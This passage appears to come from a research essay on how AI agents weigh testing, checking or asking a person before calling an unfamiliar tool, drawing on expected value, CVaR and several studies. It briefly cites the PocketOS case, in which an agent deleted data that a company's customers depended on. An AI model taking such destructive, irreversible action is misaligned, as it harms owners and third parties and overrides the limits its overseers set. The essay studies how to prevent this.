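The study also gives a shortcut, which is to commit if q is greater than d. This is exact with two boxes, because one check shows which box is correct and is worth d. With three boxes, it can lead to too much checking. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and d is 0.55, an agent following the shortcut would check, but checking is worth only 0.43 and committing is worth 0.50.

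Qwen3-8B played 100 of these games in each of four conditions. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Condition | Matched the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no thinking | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, thinking | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no thinking | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, thinking | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

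A model without the probabilities can't know which box is most likely, so the jump from 23% to 94% isn't good evidence of better reasoning. In one published transcript, a model without them assumed that the three boxes were equally likely and, on that assumption, correctly worked out that it should guess immediately. The rise from 20% to 94% when the model had the probabilities and could also think is better evidence about reasoning.

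### Smaller gains on realistic tasks

In the second task, the model answers questions about little-known facts and may first retrieve a document. It should retrieve if d times its chance of being right with the document is at least its chance of being right without it. Over 1,000 questions, always retrieving earned an average reward of 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226. With thinking but no stated probabilities, the model earned 0.283. It tended to answer if a plausible candidate came to mind and to retrieve otherwise, with little regard to how much retrieving would reduce the reward. Adding the probabilities raised the average reward to 0.293.

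The third task is closest to testing a tool. The agent has to load a data file without knowing its delimiter, its quote character or whether to skip a header row. It can run a unit test that reveals one of these, or guess and run its code to see the result. Filenames give hints about the format, which a small separate model turns into probabilities.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.229 |
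| Prompt with probabilities | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 0.268 |

An agent trained by reinforcement learning without probabilities always ran a unit test before its first attempt at the code, even when a failed attempt cost only half as much as a test. The agent trained with probabilities changed its approach as the costs changed. It beat the other agent by a statistically significant margin at two of the four cost settings, those where code attempts cost least. At three of the four, it did not do significantly better than a fixed rule that used the filename probabilities and always tried the code first. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the probabilities, and less from weighing them against the costs.

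Bad probabilities can also be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues scrambled 40% of the predictions, the average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the trained agent that had no probabilities. When they made the predictions confidently wrong, the average fell to 0.203.

### What a discount leaves out

In all three tasks, a check takes away a share of the reward but can't do damage. The unit tests are perfectly reliable, and no action can bring the total below 0, so an agent that destroyed the file would score the same as one that misread it. The study also tests only one model, Qwen3-8B.

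The study's optimal policy maximizes the average reward, and a cautious agent would often choose differently. In the game with probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, committing to the most likely box at once gives nothing 32% of the time, so its CVaR at α = 0.3 is 0. If the agent instead checks that box first and, when it is empty, commits to the next most likely one, it receives 0.2 in 96% of cases, for a CVaR of 0.17. An agent maximizing CVaR at this level should therefore check first, even though that departs from the study's optimal policy.

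### Choosing what to ask

An agent may also have to invent its own checks. Grand, Pepe and colleagues studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), using a version of Battleship. A "captain" sees part of an 8 × 8 board and on each turn either fires at a tile or asks a yes-or-no question, with at most 40 shots and 15 questions. A "spotter" who sees the whole board answers the questions.

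Their program keeps a large sample of the boards that could still be the true one. The language model proposes questions, and the program calculates the information gain of each. If a question has probability p of a true answer of yes, and the spotter errs with probability ε, the gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. With ε = 0.1, a question with an even chance of yes gives 0.53 bits and one with a 10% chance gives 0.21. The program then works out the chance that the next shot will hit, averaged over the possible answers to the best question. It asks the question if 0.95 times that chance exceeds the chance of a hit now.

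With these calculations, Llama-4-Scout's targeting score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means hitting every ship tile without a miss. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without them. With them, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost.

When the program chose only the questions, the two weaker models gained more information, but their targeting scores rose by less than 0.03. They couldn't turn the answers into good shots, and improved substantially only when the program also chose where to fire. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with either questions or shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use similar strategies internally. They did not test GPT-5 with the rule for when to ask, because of the expense.

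The program works because someone can write code that generates every legal Battleship board. An agent with an unfamiliar tool has no comparable way to generate the possible effects of using it. Trying the tool could also do harm, unlike asking a question in Battleship.

### Stopping too early

Models exploring by trial and error often settle on an option too soon. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the best setting of a list of true-or-false variables. Each task contained traps that looked good early on. The researchers compared the models with simple programs. The program for the curve spent 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far.

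The program for each task outperformed every model. With 36 queries on the tree, GPT-5 reached 0.58 of the best possible reward, compared with 0.94 for the program. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 0.75. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting cannot help an agent that already explores optimally in these tasks.

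Studies of bandit problems also found too little exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to a poor option unless the prompt explicitly told them to explore. Training did not always prevent this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to imitate an upper-confidence-bound method often earned more reward than that method, but could permanently abandon an option after a few low rewards.

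These models stop too soon, while the file-reading agent tests every time. Both follow a habit that their training or prompt happened to produce, and adjust it too little to the value of the next observation. Stopping too soon with an unknown tool might mean using it after it passes one test, when a second independent test would raise the average from 5.4 to 6.68.

### Whether models respond to stated penalties

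*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more careful as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. The model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 10 this is 90.9%, the same threshold as for outright use in the running example, where the loss is also ten times the gain.

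The researchers varied the penalty λ from 0.1 to 100. The models rarely declined at any penalty, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty. The researchers then used ordinary code to apply the threshold to that same confidence. The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty.

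| Model | Model decides | Code applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The code helped every model, but declining every question would have scored 0 and beaten them all. The code can't correct the models' overconfidence. GPT-5 nano probably came closest to 0 because its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the code declined nearly all its questions.

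Models do much better when they only have to decide whether to gamble. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. On hard science questions, six models refused only 6% to 42% of the time, although refusing was always best. When the researchers replaced the questions with a bare choice among boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could do the expected-value reasoning but often failed to apply it while also answering a question and judging their own confidence.

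Using separate calls to answer, state a confidence and decide helped when the penalty for errors was large. With a gain of 1 for a correct answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement. When the penalty was small, separate calls slightly lowered the average score because the models refused questions they should have attempted.

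Barkan and colleagues found more orderly behaviour when models accepted or declined paid coding tasks. They worked out a utility function that approximately described each model's choices, given the model's own stated chances of success. Every function rose with profit, as a rational agent's would, and its curvature gave an estimate of the model's risk aversion. The models were overconfident about their chances of success, so reasonable choices could still lose money. Accepting or declining a contract is more like the bare gamble than like answering a hard question, which may explain why the models did better here than in the penalty experiments.

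*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) proposes a similar method for medical decisions. A model estimates the probability of an illness and, in a separate query, chooses to diagnose, rule out or defer. The method then infers the losses that would make those choices sensible. An owner could infer α the same way. If an agent estimates p at 10% and declines the running example's test that never misses, it is acting as though α were below 0.3. If it runs the test at 10% but declines at 15%, its α lies between 0.3 and 0.45.

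No one appears to have tested whether an agent told to maximise CVaR at a given α chooses tool calls that do so. The closest work is *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a single model to adapt to different CVaR levels that the user sets at run time. Its evaluation relies mainly on reward or cost scores from other models, and it leaves open how to choose α.

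### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B on technical support for simulated phone customers. Its method counts how often each fault occurs in past conversations, then solves for the policy with the lowest expected cost. A program carries out that policy, and the language model handles only the turns the program doesn't cover.

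On the last of three sets of 114 cases, Opus 5.5 solved 110 alone and 112 with the program. It still tended to ask about faults that never occurred before asking about the most common one, but this rarely made it fail a case. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 alone and 109 with the program. It mostly failed by passing the customer to a human while there were still checks to try.

On another set, Qwen3.8-27B with the program solved 102 cases when it used the calculated order of checks and 97 when it used a random order. Most of the improvement therefore came from finishing the checks rather than from better calculating what each was worth.

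A simulated coding task gives a cleaner comparison because its probabilities are known. When a language model chose each move, a task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes on average. When a solver chose the moves using a language model's probability estimates, it took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. The estimates were good enough, so the 8% to 10% of extra time came from the model's own choices.

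The solver did not have the lowest cost on every task. Vatsa and Eiers also had agents sort failed software tests into real faults and random failures, where a missed fault took up two hours of a developer's time. On the cases with complete records, the solver's policy cost $14.16 per failure. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prices and probabilities in its prompt, cost $13.23, and so did a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then calling a person. The difference between the solver and the simple rule was not statistically significant.

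So a current frontier model can still choose its checks in a poor order, though the loss in these tasks is small. These results are weak evidence about rare, severe harm, because all the scores are averages and no task includes a loss as large as a deleted database. The experiments with high penalties used smaller or older models, and it is unclear whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would decline more often than those models did.

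### Reasoning in text or calculating in code

A designer can let the model weigh the trade-off in its own reasoning, as Calibrate-Then-Act does, or take only estimates from the model and do the calculation in ordinary code. *Position* (2026) argues for the second approach. It claims that language models don't need to apply Bayes' rule themselves if an external controller updates the probabilities and makes another tool call only when the expected improvement is greater than the cost.

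The penalty experiments are the strongest evidence for applying the decision rule in code, because doing so led to much better decisions with the same model and the same stated confidence. The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose, which helps because the code needs estimates that don't shift with the stakes. Code gives the same answer each time, and an owner can change α in one place and see exactly which calls the agent would now refuse. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) also recommends keeping the estimates separate from the rule that uses them, which lets an owner who finds a bad decision check whether p or the rule was wrong.

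Reasoning in text works better than code in situations the code doesn't cover. A model may notice halfway through a task that the tool has a dry-run option, or that a colleague has just made a backup, and take this into account without anyone rewriting the program. Reasoning in text also needs no solver. Given the probabilities, even Qwen3-8B made 94% of its box-search decisions correctly, and Qwen3.8-27B did at least as well as the solver at sorting failed tests. But 94% may not be enough when a wrong decision can delete a database, and the arithmetic for a single call is easy to put into code.

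In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model lists what the user might want, proposes actions and scores each action against each possibility. A formula then compares acting now with asking a question first. Even if the formula is exact, the answer can be wrong because every number in it comes from the model. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) scores each possible call by its expected gain minus weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition. It doesn't claim that these terms are calibrated probabilities. Such a score can rank ordinary calls, but an owner can't use it to decide whether a 2% chance of losing 100 is acceptable.

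### When the options are framed wrongly

Code compares only the options and outcomes on its list. If the list contains only the fallback, outright use and the imperfect test, the code correctly picks the test, which is worth 5.4, even though reading the documentation would have been worth 7.0.

Leaving out a possible outcome can do more damage. Suppose one harmful tool in ten would also delete the backups during the test call, for a loss of 1,000 instead of 20. The average harm from testing a harmful tool is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118, and the test that never misses averages 9 − 11.8 = −2.8. Code that omits this outcome still returns 7. A model reasoning in text may omit it too, but could still add it while working through the problem.

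The model and the code can also each add a margin for the same risk. If the model doubles its estimate of p to be safe and the code then applies CVaR at α = 0.5, the agent declines even the test that never misses, which it would have run with the original estimate. The prompt therefore has to ask for the model's best estimate, so that only the code adds a margin.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) offers a way to tell framing errors from missing information. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, gives an agent a planning problem with some facts missing, which the agent must get by asking people. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The benchmark also compares the agent's results with its results when it has all the facts from the start. If the plan is still poor with complete information, the agent has set up the problem wrongly and more questions won't help.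 An owner could run the same check with tools whose effects are already known, by giving the agent a full description of each tool and seeing whether its list of options and outcomes still leaves out the one that matters.

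## How could these pieces be combined into a rule for a single call?

An agent can combine these calculations in five steps before it calls an unfamiliar tool:

1. Write down what it would do after each possible result of the test. If it would do the same thing every time, it skips the test. A series of tests counts as one plan here, because several passes may change a decision that one pass would not.
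2. Put a ceiling on the harm the test call can do. If it cannot find one, it does not make the call.
3. Replace its estimate of p with an upper estimate based on past cases.
4. List the other ways to get the same information, such as documentation, source code, a dry run, a call on a copy of the data, or a question to the person responsible.
5. Calculate the average and the CVaR of every plan, including the fallback. It discards any plan with a lower CVaR than the fallback, picks the one with the highest average from the rest, and keeps to that plan after it sees the result.

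### Running the example through the steps

In the running example, the agent would use the tool after a pass and fall back after a failure, so the imperfect test satisfies the first step. If p were above one third, it would not, because even after a pass the chance of harm would be above 9.1%, the level at which the tool stops being worth using.

The example sets h at 20, but the agent needs a reason to believe that figure, and the PocketOS deletion showed that a guess is not enough. A good reason would be that the agent's credentials give access to only one folder, which holds at most 20 hours of work. Without such a limit, a test call may do as much harm as full use. With h = 100, even the test that never misses averages −1, the same as outright use.

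Suppose the agent gave each of 100 past tools about a 10% chance of being harmful, and 13 of them were. The upper estimate is then about 20%, the highest rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence. This estimate already allows for error in p, so α should now reflect only how much the owner dislikes large losses. Suppose the owner chooses α = 0.5.

In the table below, p is 20%. The documentation misses one harmful tool in five, as before. A call on a copy of the data costs 0.5 and misses one harmful tool in twenty. A question costs 1, and the answer is always right.

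| Plan | Average | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Outright use | −12 | −34 |
| Imperfect test | 0.8 | −8.4 |
| Test that never misses | 4 | −2 |
| Read the documentation | 4 | −2 |
| Call the tool on a copy | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Ask a person | 7 | 5 |
| Read, then ask if the page is clean | 7.2 | 5.3 |

The agent should read the documentation first and then ask, because it can skip the question if the page reveals the harm. It rejects both tests on the real data because of their CVaR, even though their averages are positive. The test that never misses would qualify under the threshold rule if its harm were below 15.

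The figures for the copy assume that all damage stays inside it. A copy of a database protects the original records, but it won't stop a tool from sending emails to the customers listed in it. A dry run has a similar weakness, because the agent has to trust that the dry-run option changes nothing.

### When to ask instead of testing

With the original p of 10%, asking a person, which has a flat fee of 1, averages 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 7 for the test that never misses. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, asking scores −1, because only the fee is lost, while the test scores −20.

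An agent that follows CVaR strictly at α = 0.10 would still choose the fallback over asking, because the fallback scores 0 and asking scores −1. It becomes willing to ask when α exceeds about 0.11, and to run the test when α exceeds 0.30.

The question is cheaper than the test as long as it costs less than ph/α. That is 2 for a risk-neutral agent and 4 for one with α = 0.5. Delay can use this up quickly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available in each period with probability a. A question then costs

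interruption + answering time + w/a

where w is the cost of waiting one period and 1/a is the average wait. If interruption and answering together cost 0.5, w is 0.25 and the person is available half the time, the total is 1. If the person is available only one period in ten, it is 3, and a risk-neutral agent should run the test instead.

Other agents' questions lengthen the wait. With the person available half the time and five such agents asking at once, the average loss per question reaches 2, the same as the test's average harm. The best question to answer first depends on the whole queue. In one example from the study, an urgent question should go first when only one other is waiting. When a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the urgent one should wait, because its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records.

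An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, since the answer can arrive while it works. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are correct. Suppose instead that the person approves a fraction e of harmful tools. With p at 10% and a cost of 1, asking averages 8 − 10e overall and −1 − 100e over the worst 10% of outcomes. Its overall average falls below that of the test that never misses once e exceeds 10%, and its worst-10% average does so once e exceeds 19%. If the person approves everything out of habit, asking averages −2 overall, which is worse than using the tool without asking.

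Published design advice mostly relies on fixed triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, and more scrutiny for actions that are costly, new or likely to affect other people. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, adds a trigger for when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, but warns that contacts must be few to avoid overloading the person. Triggers are easy to apply, but an agent that follows them may ask when no answer would change its plan. The confidence trigger also fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Triggers work better for deciding which calls need the five steps.

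### What theory promises an agent that asks for help

A more basic reason for asking comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove there that if an agent is guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it is, in any environment with computable probabilities, then with probability 1 it will either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. For a capable agent, the second outcome means a severe loss of ability.

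The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers environments where one more try of an action the agent has stopped trying would lead to that reward, so the agent has to keep trying every action. Each attempt at a destructive action has at least some fixed chance of success, so one eventually succeeds.

An agent that follows the five steps avoids this result because it has no such guarantee, but it may leave a sound tool unused forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of restraint reasonable, and note that an agent that maximises its expected reward under its own beliefs may also stop exploring.

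Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain by watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its initial beliefs include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves. The guarantee doesn't cover overall safety, because Mentee can still generalise badly and take a disastrous action when it acts on its own.

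In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent needs to consult a mentor. They score the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, computed as the product of its chances in each round. An agent that asks less and less often can still come arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the policy can be arbitrarily complicated, such an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could always avoid one.

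The positive result also requires "local generalisation", which means that advice from one situation stays nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that pursue a reward as well as safety. Their agent works out what action it would take, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

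Over T rounds, the number of questions grows at most roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. If the constants are set to 1, a million rounds would require questions in about 3% of rounds with one feature and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it assumes a perfect measure of similarity.

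That measure is hard to find for software. An agent that compares the text of commands would treat a familiar database command as safe, and would not ask the mentor, even when the address points to a live database. The mentor also sets the standard, so an agent that learns from a careless administrator may become just as careless.

### Many calls and many copies

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests that never miss, each on a different tool that has an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful. At α = 0.05, each test scores 7 and passes the rule. The chance that at least one tool is harmful is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

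Whether this matters depends on the kind of harm. If each harmful tool loses 20 and the owner can absorb it, the 1,000 tests gain about 9,850 in total, and accepting five harmful tools is reasonable. If one harmful tool could end the project, the chance of surviving all the tests is 0.7%, and Plaut and colleagues' product of survival chances is the right score. To keep the total chance of disaster below 5%, each test would need a risk below about 1 in 19,500.

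The harms may also be correlated. A thousand copies of one model might encounter the same tool at the same time, or make the same mistake about many tools. The table compares the total payoff in several cases, with p at 0.5% throughout. In the shared-result rows, all the copies use the tool at once after a passing result.

| Case | Average | CVaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
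| 1,000 independent tools, each tested | 9,850 | about 9,700 | about 9,650 |
| One tool, every copy tests it | 9,850 | 7,000 | −5,000 |
| One tool, one shared test that never misses | 9,950 | about 9,000 | about 5,000 |
| One tool, one shared imperfect test | 9,850 | about 7,000 | about −5,000 |
| One tool, up to three imperfect tests, then shared | 9,946 | about 8,900 | about 4,600 |

If the copies test independent tools, their good and bad results largely cancel out. But if they all test the same tool, there is a 0.5% chance that together they lose 20,000, and an owner with α = 0.01 should refuse.

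Sharing the result of one reliable test removes most of that danger, because the other 999 copies don't need to run it. But if the test is imperfect, sharing a false pass can lead every copy to do the full damage. Repeating the test before sharing the result largely solves this if the misses are independent. A shared result also applies only to copies that use the same version of the tool with the same permissions.

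Shared errors are a known concern in research on "algorithmic monoculture". According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that their work also showed that independent evaluators can serve society better even if each one is noisier. Copies of a language model that see different instructions will probably make less correlated errors than institutions sharing a model, but even using several models may not make the errors independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notes that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers, though how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline a researcher chooses.

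A shared harm budget lets the owner limit the total risk. Each copy requests permission from a central program, which subtracts the test's risk from the remaining budget. With a 5% limit on the chance of any irreversible harm, the budget covers ten independent tests at 0.5% each. The program should reserve the budget for the tests that gain most per unit of risk. It also needs a limit on the amount at stake. When all 1,000 copies test the same tool, the chance of any harm is only 0.5%, so a budget that counts only probability would let them all proceed.

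### Whose risk counts

The owner of one database and the developer of an agent that runs in 1,000 companies can reasonably want different values of α. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) illustrates the conflict with a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent cases would save 150 people on average by always taking the gamble, compared with 100 by always choosing the certain rescue, and the gamble has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

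The same reasoning would lead a developer to set α close to 1 for test calls. That reasoning assumes the tests are independent, which may not be true when copies of one model run them. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In the example of 1,000 independent tests, about five customers each lose 20, and the other customers' gains don't repay them.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out two approaches. An agent can represent its user and copy the user's attitude to risk, or developers can set or tightly constrain the agent's attitude. Thoma says that if users' attitudes are unknown, an attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude.

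Neither approach is enough when the harm falls on outsiders. *Ethical Risk for AI* (2025) points out that people can be wronged or harmed when they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system. The PocketOS agent deleted data that mattered to the company's customers, who presumably had no say in how the agent weighed risk. Suppose that when a harmful tool is fully used, the owner loses 100 and the owner's customers lose another 900. The imperfect test averages +5.4 if the agent counts only the owner's loss, and −12.6 if it counts both.

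A sensible division would let users choose α for losses they alone would bear. The organisation answerable to the people affected should set h and H, and include those people's losses. The developer should set limits that no user can loosen, because only the developer can see the risk across all copies.

### The objection of false precision

A critic can fairly say that the agent is guessing p, h and H, and that a score of 5.4 makes the guesses look like measurements. But an agent that decides without a calculation relies on the same guesses and hides them. With the calculation, the owner can change one input at a time and see when the decision changes. For the imperfect test, with p back at 10%:

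| Input | Assumed value | Test stops being worthwhile on average | Test stops being worthwhile at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | 10% | above 21.7% | above 10.9% |
| Gain, g | 10 | below 4 | below 9 |
| Harm of the test, h | 20 | above 87.5 | above 25 |
| Harm of full use, H | 100 | above 370 | above 120 |
| Miss rate | 20% | above 87.5% | above 25% |

A risk-neutral owner should check p and g first, since only much larger errors in the other three inputs would reverse the decision. At α = 0.5, a small error in any input would reverse it, so the owner shouldn't rely on a positive score of 0.8. Asking a person for 1 beats the fallback on average whenever p is below 90%, and at α = 0.5 whenever p is below 45%. A rough estimate of p can therefore be enough for the agent to know that it should ask.

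This reply doesn't cover outcomes missing from the list, such as deleted backups. The table can also be falsely reassuring if several inputs are wrong together, which may happen when the same model makes all the guesses.

### Would it be simpler to ban test calls?

An owner can ban testing without estimating any probabilities, and can enforce the ban with permissions. But the ban gives up the value of the tests, which for the test that never misses is 7 per tool when p is 10%. The ban can also increase harm. When p is 5%, using the tool outright averages +4.5, so a risk-neutral agent that may not test will use it without testing. Its average harm is then 5, compared with 1 if it had tested first. A ban on testing therefore makes sense only alongside a ban on using untested tools, and then the owner has to accept the risks of the fallback, such as a server that stays unpatched.

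The case for a ban is much stronger when nobody can bound h. At p = 0.5%, a test with a gain of 10 has a negative average value once its harm exceeds 1,990, and the agent cannot rule that out if its credentials reach every customer's records. A more careful estimate of p won't help much, because few agents have enough data to show that a risk is below one in a million. The owner should block that call. The owner can block the credentials rather than all testing, so that the agent can still try the tool on a disposable copy with no connection to the live system.
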